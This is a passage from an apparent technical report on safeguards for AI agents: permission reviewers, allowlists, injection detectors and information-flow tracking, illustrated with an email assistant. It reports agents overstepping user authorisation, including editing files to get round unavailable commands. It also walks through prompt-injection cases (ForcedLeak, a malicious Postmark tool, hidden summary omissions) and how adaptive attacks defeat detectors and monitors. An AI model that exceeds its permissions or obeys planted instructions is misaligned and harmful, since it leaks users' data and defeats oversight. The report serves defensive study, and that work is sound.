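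In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of something similar earlier as approval of the new call. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

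Later changes lowered the miss rate for deliberate attacks. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded and withheld others. Anthropic then gave the reviewing model more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

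The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure makes the new version look slightly better than it is, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making the changes. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement is general. But that result doesn't update the 17% figure, because these attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do by itself, and overreach is harder to recognise.

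### How many alarms are real

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but harmless calls vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small share of them can produce most of the alarms. The proportion of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, the share of all calls that are harmful. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of real alarms = (1 − m) × b ÷ [(1 − m) × b + f × (1 − b)]

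Nobody has published a reliable base rate of harmful calls for coding agents, so the table uses three assumed rates, each combined with the March figures of 17% for misses and 0.4% for false alarms.

| Harmful calls | Harmful calls in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |

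If one call in a thousand is harmful, about five out of six alarms are false. Most alarms are real only if more than about one call in 200 is harmful. In 10,000 calls at the one-in-a-thousand rate, the first stage alone would catch slightly more of the harmful calls (9.3 of the 10), but it would also raise 849 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 90 would be real.

The effect of a false alarm depends on who receives it. An agent usually finds another way to do the task and loses a little time. If every alarm went to a person, that person would see mostly false ones, and people stop reading alarms when most are false.

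About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include at least one block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that auto mode is useful. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block, so false alarms alone could produce that figure unless Gusto's sessions are much shorter.

### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have mostly chosen harder cases than Anthropic did, and found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for work on servers and software deployments. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which systems the agent may touch, how many or at what risk. In attempting these requests, the agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the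 user had authorised.

One reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which the reviewing model never receives. Agents often edited a file to get the same effect when the command they would normally use wasn't available. Among the 160 actions that did reach the model, it still blocked only 29.7% of the harmful ones, compared with 31.9% of the harmless ones, so a block gave practically no indication of whether an action was harmful.

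Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately picked ambiguous requests, which are less common in ordinary work. They also ran their test in the spring, before the changes that followed Apollo's attacks. Still, their finding matches Anthropic's own account of its misses. The model is weakest at judging how far the user's permission extends, and identifying overreach usually depends on that judgment.

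*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various defences leave open, had Claude Code propose a series of test calls. Auto mode allowed every call that the user's own message asked for. Anthropic mostly intended this, since the reviewing model treats the user's messages as evidence of consent. But auto mode therefore offers little protection to a user who asks for something harmful by mistake or pastes in a stranger's text that contains a request. Since August, Anthropic has described one category, sending code or secrets outside, that the model should refuse even when the user asks for it.

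OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review, but there is less evidence about it. By default, Codex confines the agent to its workspace, and Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks using injected instructions succeeded against Codex with Auto-review on. That rate is for the whole product, so it can't be compared with a reviewing model's miss rate. OpenAI has released a new version since the test.

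Neither a person nor a reviewing model can always predict a command's effect from its text. For example, "make clean" runs whatever clean-up steps a project's files define, which may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless twin that differs only in the tool's code. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode.

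On a broader set of 682 tasks, which included injected instructions, agent mistakes and dangerous requests, the figures were 19.7% and 14.8%. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as auto mode's reviewer and a model from another company as the agent, so these results aren't for the product as sold. Their runs without approval also used different software around the agent, so the small differences may not come entirely from the reviewer.

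A stricter reviewer isn't much of a solution. When Wu and colleagues gave their own reviewing model the full conversation but no information about what the command does, harm fell to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but the model also blocked 61.8% of their harmless counterparts because it couldn't tell the two apart. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect, and gives the reviewing model a short report. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

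With that report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 1% of the twins. The most controlled comparison was in Claude Code, where Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper but kept the same agent and reviewing model. The harm rate on tasks with hidden damage fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

Neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew about Caper. A malicious tool might behave well during the trial run and do its damage later. Willison similarly worries that, in auto mode, a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions could lead the agent to fetch a second package that steals data.

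A trial run also works only for effects that the software can undo, and it can't undo sending an email. But an email assistant needs trial runs less. A call to send a message contains the recipient and the full text, so a check on the address needs only the call.

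## Recipient allowlists and other fixed rules

Ordinary code can check an email's recipient address against an allowlist before the message goes out, so the check needs no person or second model.

### What a fixed rule computes

A fixed rule takes a proposed tool call and returns one of three answers: allow, deny or ask. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a framework for running agents inside other software, writes this as a function:

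D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, ask, deny}

T is the set of tools, A is the set of possible arguments, and Σ is the current state of the system, such as the number of emails it has sent today. P is the policy, the set of all rules in force. "Ask" passes the call to a person, and the protection then depends on how well that person reviews it.

Rules in a policy can conflict, so the policy needs an order of precedence. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. Anthropic's example is a rule that denies every command starting with "aws", which controls Amazon's cloud services. That rule also blocks "aws s3 ls", which only lists storage contents, even if the user has specifically allowed it.

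A single call may also contain several things to check. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each command, file path and network address in a call separately, then applies the strictest result to the whole call. If an item is on neither the blocked list nor the permitted list, the system asks the user to decide. By the same logic, an email to one known address and one unknown address needs approval.

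The code can check only values it receives as separate arguments. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an agent that approves invoices. The agent's policy accepts only vendors in the company's registry, requires a person to approve amounts above $10,000 and rejects anything above $50,000. If the agent proposes an invoice for $1.2 million, the code compares the amount with the limit and rejects it. If the agent instead wrote "please approve the Acme invoice", another model would have to interpret the sentence, and the decision could vary.

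### A policy for the email assistant

A policy for the email assistant can be built up in four stages, each added to the ones before. The numbers are only examples.

| Stage | Rule | What it newly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The assistant may search, read, archive, attach and send. It may not delete messages or set up automatic forwarding. | Lost mail, and copies that leave without any further call |
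| Recipient list | Every address in the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields must be on the user's contact list. Any other address needs her approval. | Mail to strangers that she hasn't approved |
| Limits | Attachments may go only to colleagues and named outside contacts. The assistant may send 20 emails a day and archive 50 messages per request. | Files sent to casual contacts, mass mailings and wholesale archiving |
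| Task permissions | The assistant may take only the actions, and write only to the people, that the current request calls for. | Ordinary actions that have nothing to do with the request |

The tool list is the simplest to write, but the user now has to delete old newsletters herself. It also doesn't restrict arguments. *ToolFence* (2026) illustrates this with a banking tool, where the model can still supply any recipient once a list permits send_money.

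The allowlist check has to cover the "cc" and "bcc" fields as well as the "to" field, because everyone in them receives the same message. It has to split each field into separate addresses, put each address into a standard form and look for an exact match on the list. A check that reads only the first address in a field misses the rest, and one that accepts any address containing the company's name can let through an outside address that includes it.

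Limits on volume require stored state, in this case a count of what the assistant has already done. They don't identify harmful calls, but they can hold an assistant that has gone wrong to 20 bad emails instead of 2,000. Stored state also allows rules about sequences of calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes VIGIL, a system that checks the order of calls and how values pass from one to another.

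### Permissions for one task

A contact list might permit 200 addresses at any time, even when the current request involves only one. Task permissions replace the list with a narrow policy for each request. Few users would write a policy before every request, so several recent systems have a model write it.

In *Sapien* (2026), a model reads the user's request and the tool documentation and writes the policy before the agent starts work. The model hasn't seen any emails or web pages, so text planted in them can't influence the policy. Code then checks every call against the policy. *ToolFence* uses a similarly isolated model and sorts arguments into types. Some have to match the user's request. Others have to come from a particular field in the result of a particular tool, such as the account number on the invoice that the user asked to pay. The agent may freely choose the rest, such as the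 wording of a message.

*CapLite* (2026), a defence designed for small models, also fixes the actions in advance. A planning model that sees only the request and the tool documentation lists up to ten calls, with placeholders for values it doesn't have yet. Nothing the agent reads later can add, remove or reorder the calls that change something. Before each of these calls runs, code checks that every sensitive argument, such as a recipient, exactly matches a value in the request. If the user writes "send it to my accountant", the address appears only in a tool result, so CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

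The check is fixed, but the policy still comes from a model that can misread the request. If the model takes "tidy my inbox" to include deletion, the code will allow deletion. Zhao and colleagues have the user confirm the derived rules before the first tool call. This amounts to approving a plan and has the same weakness, because the user hasn't yet seen any of the calls. *Sapien* sends denials back to the agent rather than the user, so an overly narrow policy causes extra attempts but no user prompts.

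### A decision made in advance

An allowlist is also a human decision, but someone makes it before the agent attempts a call, with time to ask a colleague or look up an address. The code then applies that decision the same way to every call, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. The rule also applies when nobody is watching. Anthropic says that deny rules in Claude Code block a call in every mode, including the one that skips approval prompts.

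The owner can test a rule before relying on it. She could run the recipient list against last year's sent mail and count the messages it would have stopped, which gives an exact false alarm rate for that year. A colleague or an auditor can read the list line by line and see who changed it and when.

Rules can also catch some things an attentive person misses, such as a changed account number on a regular supplier's invoice, because code can compare the number with the one in the company's records. O'Reilly recommends this kind of check, in which the model may extract a value from an email but the gate verifies it against a separate record. The check works only if nobody can update that record by sending an email.

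An allowlist contains only what its author foresaw, and an entry stays on it until someone removes it, even if the reason for adding it no longer applies.

### Stricter rules under attack

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much each increase in strictness adds. Their test environment had 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools read information, and the other seven could take actions such as sending email, deleting files or changing the settings of industrial equipment. In each attack episode, the agent read a tool result containing a planted instruction. A separate program, which took no account of the defences, checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

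The researchers ran 156 episodes for each model and each level of strictness. They also worked out how many of 33 effective attack variants each set of rules would let through if a model proposed them.

| Rules | Goal carried out, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Goal carried out, Qwen2.5-7B | Variants let through, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | All |
| Tool list | 42% | 67% | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 18 |
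| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% | 6 |
| Task permissions | 1% | 8% | 1 |

Checking the arguments helped most, and the tool list helped least because an attacker can often use a tool that the task needs.

In these runs the hardened checks did no better than the simple ones, although they let through a third as many variants. Nobody adapted the planted instructions to the defence, and the models didn't try different ways of writing an argument. In a simulation, an attacker who did try different ways, with up to 25 attempts, beat the simple checks in 85% of campaigns and the hardened ones in 31%. A developer who tests a rule only against fixed attacks may therefore never discover that it was carelessly written.

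With task permissions, 2 attacks succeeded against the smaller model and 12 against the larger one. All 14 occurred in one task, where the agent was allowed to write a report about a pressure reading and the planted text led it to write something false. If the episodes were spread evenly, each model faced that task 12 times, so the larger model wrote a false report every time. Both the tool and the destination were allowed, and Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking can't help in such cases.

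The low figures for task permissions partly result from the study's design. The study used the same list of authorised actions to set the permissions and to score the results, so the rules had no gaps by the study's own standard, though a real policy would have some. In a simulation with a model that always obeyed the attacker, average harm was 0.7 on a ten-point scale with the full policy. It rose to 1.6 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and to 3.2 when that chance was 60%.

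Both models are also small, and the researchers wrote all 13 tasks themselves. A more capable model would probably follow planted instructions less often, which would lower the percentages but not change which actions the rules permit. In runs without an attacker, the rules also blocked some of the smaller model's own unauthorised calls.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five recent, stronger models. On three benchmarks with instructions planted in web or local content, at least 92.8% of attacks failed without ClawGuard, and all failed with it. Attacks hidden in tools or in skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts) were harder to stop. On three benchmarks of such attacks, the average share that failed was 57–76% without ClawGuard and 87–94% with it. ClawGuard also removes secrets from calls, has a model inspect skills and sends unclear calls to the user, so the fixed rules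 account for only part of the improvement.

### A trusted domain that changed hands

In July 2025 Noma Security reported a flaw it named ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. Businesses on the platform can publish a web form for prospective customers, and an outsider could plant instructions in the form's description field. The agent followed them only when an employee asked it to process the entry. It then collected customer data and sent the data out in a request for an image.

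Salesforce had a list of domains from which its pages could load content, which should have blocked a request to an unknown server. But one Salesforce-related domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Researchers demonstrated the weakness. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes what an attacker could have done and reports no actual theft.

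The code correctly allowed the destination because it was on the list. Salesforce had trusted the domain because of who owned it, but the list contained only the domain's name, so the entry didn't change when the registration lapsed. Saltzer and Schroeder saw a similar problem in remembering the result of an earlier check.

Salesforce acknowledged the report within three days, according to the timeline in ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. It regained control of the domain and on 8 September began restricting its agents' output to a list of trusted web addresses. This fix was another allowlist, enforced more strictly, and it could fail in the same way if a listed domain expires. Giving entries an end date or regularly checking who owns each domain would reduce that risk. Email allowlists need the same care, because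 when a supplier closes and lets its domain lapse, the next owner can receive mail sent to the old address.

Claude Code's auto mode guards against destinations that change during a session. It trusts the remote copies of a project that were set up when the session started, but not one that somebody adds or points to a new address later.

A trusted website can forward visitors to an untrusted one, so a check on the first address may miss the real destination. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives this as one reason for not relying on a list of trusted sites. OpenAI instead lets the agent load a link automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. For any other address, the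 agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning. The rule is meant only to stop data leaking through the address, so a page that passes can still contain false or malicious text.

### Harm through a permitted recipient

Mail to the user's own address can leak data, even though that address looks like the safest entry on a recipient list. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent send mail there without approval. Willison (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that such a message could include images from outside websites. When the user opened it, the request for an image could send data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files. Nobody had checked the address that received this request. A fixed rule can prevent this by blocking outside images in messages that an agent writes, or by checking the images' addresses in the same way as recipients.

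A tool can add a recipient after the check. In 2025 someone published a package that posed as a tool for sending mail through the email service Postmark. Postmark says the package's creator built trust over 15 versions before adding code that secretly copied messages to an outside server. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package had 1,500 downloads a week and that the theft took one added line of code. The agent's call contained the right recipients, so a gate between the model and the tool would have allowed it. A rule at the mail service, which handles the finished message, could have detected the extra address. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

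A similar gap can appear when an agent has two ways to reach the same data. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, Claude Code can open files with its built-in tools or through programs it starts from the shell, and a control on one path doesn't automatically cover the other.

A rule can check for images and extra addresses, but it is harder to write one that picks the right recipient when two are permitted. Both Annas are on the contact list, and both receive attachments every week. Code can at least detect that a name matches more than one contact and show the user both addresses. That would interrupt her each time she gives only Anna's first name, and she would still have to pick the right one.

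### New recipients

A recipient list also stops legitimate mail, because new clients, job applicants and replacement contacts at a supplier aren't on it yet. Suppose the assistant sends 3 emails a day to new addresses. In a month with 20 working days, the user gets 60 prompts about harmless messages. If a planted instruction tries to send her mail to a stranger once that month, only one of the 61 prompts is about an attack. OpenAI warns that such false alarms can teach people to click through prompts without thinking.

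Maintaining allowlists is a similar burden for businesses. When Salesforce began enforcing its new allowlist, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk a service interruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

The burden depends on how varied the agent's work is. An assistant that writes only to colleagues may go months without needing a new entry. The O'Reilly article contrasts specialised agents with a general one that might summarise a file, write code, run it and query company data in one session. A permanent list covering all four tasks would allow more than any one of them needs, so the article recommends granting access for each action and withdrawing it straight afterwards.

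### Rules that grow wider

Users often respond to interruptions by widening the rules. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so an agent allowed to start Python with any arguments can do almost anything. If the last two figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that barely restricted the agent.

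The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these users may run the agent in a sealed environment, where a broad rule does little damage, and the figures don't count them separately. Still, the figures contrast with Yan's experiment, in which participants set standing rules before the assistant had ever interrupted them and rarely chose "allow".

Claude Code's auto mode suspends such broad rules until the user switches to another mode. Another safeguard is to make widening a policy a separate decision. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Progent, a system that requires approval before a policy can expand. With the email assistant, the user could then approve one new address from a prompt but would have to open the settings to allow a whole domain.

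### The four test calls

The stages of the email policy build on each other, so the table shows the result after each addition.

| Test call | Tool list | Plus recipient list | Plus limits | Plus task permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded inbox | Runs | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |
| Wrong Anna | Runs | Runs | Runs | Needs approval |
| Tidied inbox | Denied | Denied | Denied | Denied |
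| False statement | Runs | Runs | Runs | Depends on the request |

With a recipient allowlist, preventing the agent from forwarding the user's inbox to a stranger depends on her refusing when prompted. Limiting the agent's permissions to what its task requires removes the need for a prompt, because summarising unread mail doesn't require sending anything.

A message to the wrong Anna passes every permanent rule. Under task permissions like those in *CapLite*, the user has to confirm the address, because she wrote only "Anna" and the address came from her contacts. If she had typed the right address in her request, the code could have blocked the wrong one without asking her.

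In the inbox-tidying example, the assistant can't delete messages because its tool list doesn't include permission to delete. It can still archive up to 50 messages.

If the user asked only for a summary, task permissions also stop the false statement, because summarizing doesn't require writing to accounts. But if she asked the assistant to answer accounts' questions, it has permission to send this kind of message to this person. The claim that she approved the invoice came from a stranger's email, but neither the tool's name nor its arguments show that.

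## Injection controls: detection, training and tracking of untrusted data

Injection controls deal with the text that an agent reads before it proposes a call. Detection, marking and training are meant to stop the model from following planted instructions. In case the model follows them anyway, tracking limits what it can do after reading text from an untrusted source.

### Detecting and marking planted text

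A detector is usually a small model trained on ordinary text and known attacks. It reads each tool result and estimates whether the text contains an instruction aimed at the agent. The software can then withhold the text or add a warning.

In Claude Code, Anthropic runs a detector over files, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools before the agent reads them. When something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the detector adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and go by what the user asked for. A false alarm does little harm because the agent still gets the text. But the warning helps only if the agent follows it, and the agent is the model that the attacker is trying to redirect. If the warning fails, the reviewing model still checks the resulting call.

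Email is difficult for detectors because ordinary messages often contain instructions. A client might write "Please send me the signed contract by Friday", and the user may want her assistant to act on it. An attacker can use the same tone. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that many successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging much more harmless text.

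Marking identifies which text is data but leaves the agent's own model to judge how to handle it. In spotlighting, the best-known version, software puts special markers on untrusted text and the system prompt explains them. Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Spotlighting's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on GPT models from above 50% to below 2%.

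Aljumaily and colleagues got weaker results with their two small Qwen models. With no defence, the models proposed the attacker's call in 67% and 86% of episodes. A warning in the prompt plus spotlighting reduced these rates to 47% and 42%, and adding a detector reduced them to 12% and 0%. With all three defences, the larger model still completed every harmless task. The smaller model's completion rate fell from 50% to 37%, but that drop could be due to chance, as there were 78 harmless runs per setting.

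### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to weigh instructions by their source. This ranking, called an instruction hierarchy, puts the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then anything a tool returns. The model trains on tasks that contain planted instructions and learns to keep doing what the user asked.

The ranking can't be absolute, because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions it finds. A user who asks it to work through the to-do list in her notes, for example, is telling it to follow instructions in a file. The model has to decide how far that permission goes, and an item planted by an attacker may look much like the others.

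After training, a model still receives trusted and untrusted text in one stream. It is only less likely to follow instructions in the untrusted text, and how much less likely has to be measured.

### How often attacks succeed against current models

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts, because an attacker can send a mailbox as many messages as they like and needs only one to work.

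The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, compares several models on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
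| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Even at 0.2%, if someone sent one message of this quality to 100,000 people whose assistants ran on Opus 5, about 200 of the assistants would follow its instructions.

Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with its competitors', which is a reason for some caution. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around a model's rules, so that claim doesn't show how often injected instructions succeed.

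Older figures show that repeated attempts can quickly raise an attacker's chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks, also in a Gray Swan benchmark, succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower actual figure suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so repeated attempts help mainly in the weaker ones.

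The rate also depends heavily on the attacker and the environment. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker that adapts to its target succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, versus 0.5% for the same model in the comparison above. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 7.03% to 2.09%. Without those safeguards, attackers hijacked the agent in a web browser about 31% of the time.

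Opus 5 appears to have closed much of that gap. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% of scenarios.

Gray Swan also ran a public competition sponsored by AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

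In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it, so the rate for harmful actions alone would be higher. But attacking was easier than it would be for a stranger sending an email, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew the exact call they were trying to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often they happen in practice. Successes came at a roughly constant rate throughout, so participants weren't running out of ideas.

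These models are now old. Gray Swan has rerun the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) about a model from the company Reflection.

Other 2026 tests found higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, found that 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded when a model judged the results, and 15.4% under a stricter automatic check. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs, so users would rarely learn of an attempted attack.

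*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents from material containing planted text. Attacks succeeded 84–90% of the time against three small open models and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 never obeyed text telling it to override its instructions, and leaked data in 2% of the attacks that asked for this. Since four types of attack succeeded 5% of the time or less against Sonnet 5, some other type must have succeeded well over 10% of the time. A low rate of data theft may therefore be a poor guide to whether planted text can distort what a model writes.

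### Why low test scores can mislead

Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could study each defence and adapt to it. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

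Every approach described so far failed against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained against injection, the rates were 2% and 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. In a separate contest with over 500 participants, successful attacks were found in every case tested.

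A defence trained on known attacks can score well by recognising them, but a real attacker can write a new one. Tests with fixed attacks missed the flaws in careless argument checks for the same reason.

The 90% figures don't mean that nine out of ten malicious emails would work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the tests of detectors, showed them the detector's score after each attempt. A stranger emailing someone usually gets no feedback. Some of the 12 defences also targeted jailbreaks rather than injection. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited defence that blocks unsophisticated attacks.

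Models have improved a good deal since that study appeared in October 2025, as the Opus 5 results show. But the comparison in the Opus 5 system card stops at 15 attempts, so it doesn't show how the model would hold up against someone who spent weeks attacking it. According to the news site TechFeed, the comparison draws on a set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. In December OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The published rates are useful for comparing models and judging the risk from casual attacks, but they don't set a limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

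### Labels on data

Tracking doesn't depend on recognising an attack, because ordinary code checks the provenance labels on the data behind a call before the call runs.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme for agents. Each label has two parts, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and in the simplest version is either trusted or untrusted. Confidentiality records who may see the data, and can be either a level (public or secret) or a list of permitted readers.

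Data derived from several sources takes the most restrictive label among them. If z is derived from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both.

| Sources | Label of the result |
|---|---|
| Trusted and untrusted | Untrusted |
| Public and secret | Secret |
| Readable by A, B, C and readable by B, C, D | Readable by B and C |

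The last row follows because someone who may read only one of the two sources shouldn't receive a text that mixes them.

Tracking untrusted data is harder with a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context window influenced a particular output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so each output takes the combined label of everything in the context. Once the agent has read an email from a stranger, its context is untrusted, and so is every call it proposes from then on.

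### Two policies for the email assistant

Costa and colleagues define two policies that use these labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls the policies trusted action and permitted flow.

- Trusted action: a call with real consequences may run only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. The policy can also require particular arguments, such as the recipient, to be trusted.
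- Permitted flow: a call that sends data may run only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, then R has to be a subset of S.

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise her five unread messages, one of which is the spam from the forwarded-inbox case.

1. Her request is trusted and contains nothing confidential. The context starts with that label.
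2. The assistant calls the tool that reads mail. Reading has no consequences outside the session, so neither policy applies.
3. The five messages arrive. The software labels their text untrusted and lists the sender and recipients of each as its permitted readers. She is the only person on all five lists, so anything that draws on all five is for her alone.
4. The planted text persuades the model to propose an email containing her inbox to an outside address.
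5. Trusted action denies the call, because untrusted text was in the context when the model proposed it. Permitted flow denies it too, because the outside address is not a permitted reader.
6. The assistant can still show her the summary, since she may read all of it.

The checks give the same answer however the spam is worded, including wording that no detector has met before.

Permitted flow alone would stop the leak but not the hijacking, so an attacker could still make the assistant send harmless-looking lies to permitted readers. Trusted action alone would let the user send a confidential file to someone new. Costa and colleagues accept this second risk because a decision made in a trusted context is presumably what the user intended.

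That presumption fails when the model makes a mistake. In the case of the wrong Anna, suppose only the user, her business partner and Anna Berg may read the draft contract, but the assistant addresses it to Anna Lind. Trusted action allows the call because no untrusted text was involved. Permitted flow denies it because Anna Lind isn't on the list, so a rule meant to stop theft would also prevent an accidental leak.

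It does so only if the system requires permitted flow. Kolluri and colleagues let a call that sends data run if it satisfies either policy, so the contract would go to the wrong Anna. Requiring both policies would catch the error, but it would also stop the user from deliberately sending a file to a new reader until she changed the label.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Strict tracking can make an agent nearly useless. If the user asks the assistant to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, reading the emails makes the context untrusted, and the trusted action policy blocks the agent from sending the summary. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The table gives the share of tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

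| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, recovers some of the loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, in which two models divide the work. A planning model can call tools but doesn't see untrusted text. A quarantined model can read that text but has no tools. The request for a summary then runs like this:

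1. The planning model calls the tool that reads mail. The software stores the three messages and shows the planning model only a name for them, such as "emails_1".
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise emails_1. The software stores the summary under another name, without showing it to the planning model.
3. The planning model proposes an email to the colleague with the stored summary as its body.
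4. The software inserts the text, checks the labels and sends the message.

The planning model chose the tool and the recipient from the user's request alone, so the call satisfies trusted action as long as the policy allows untrusted text in the body.

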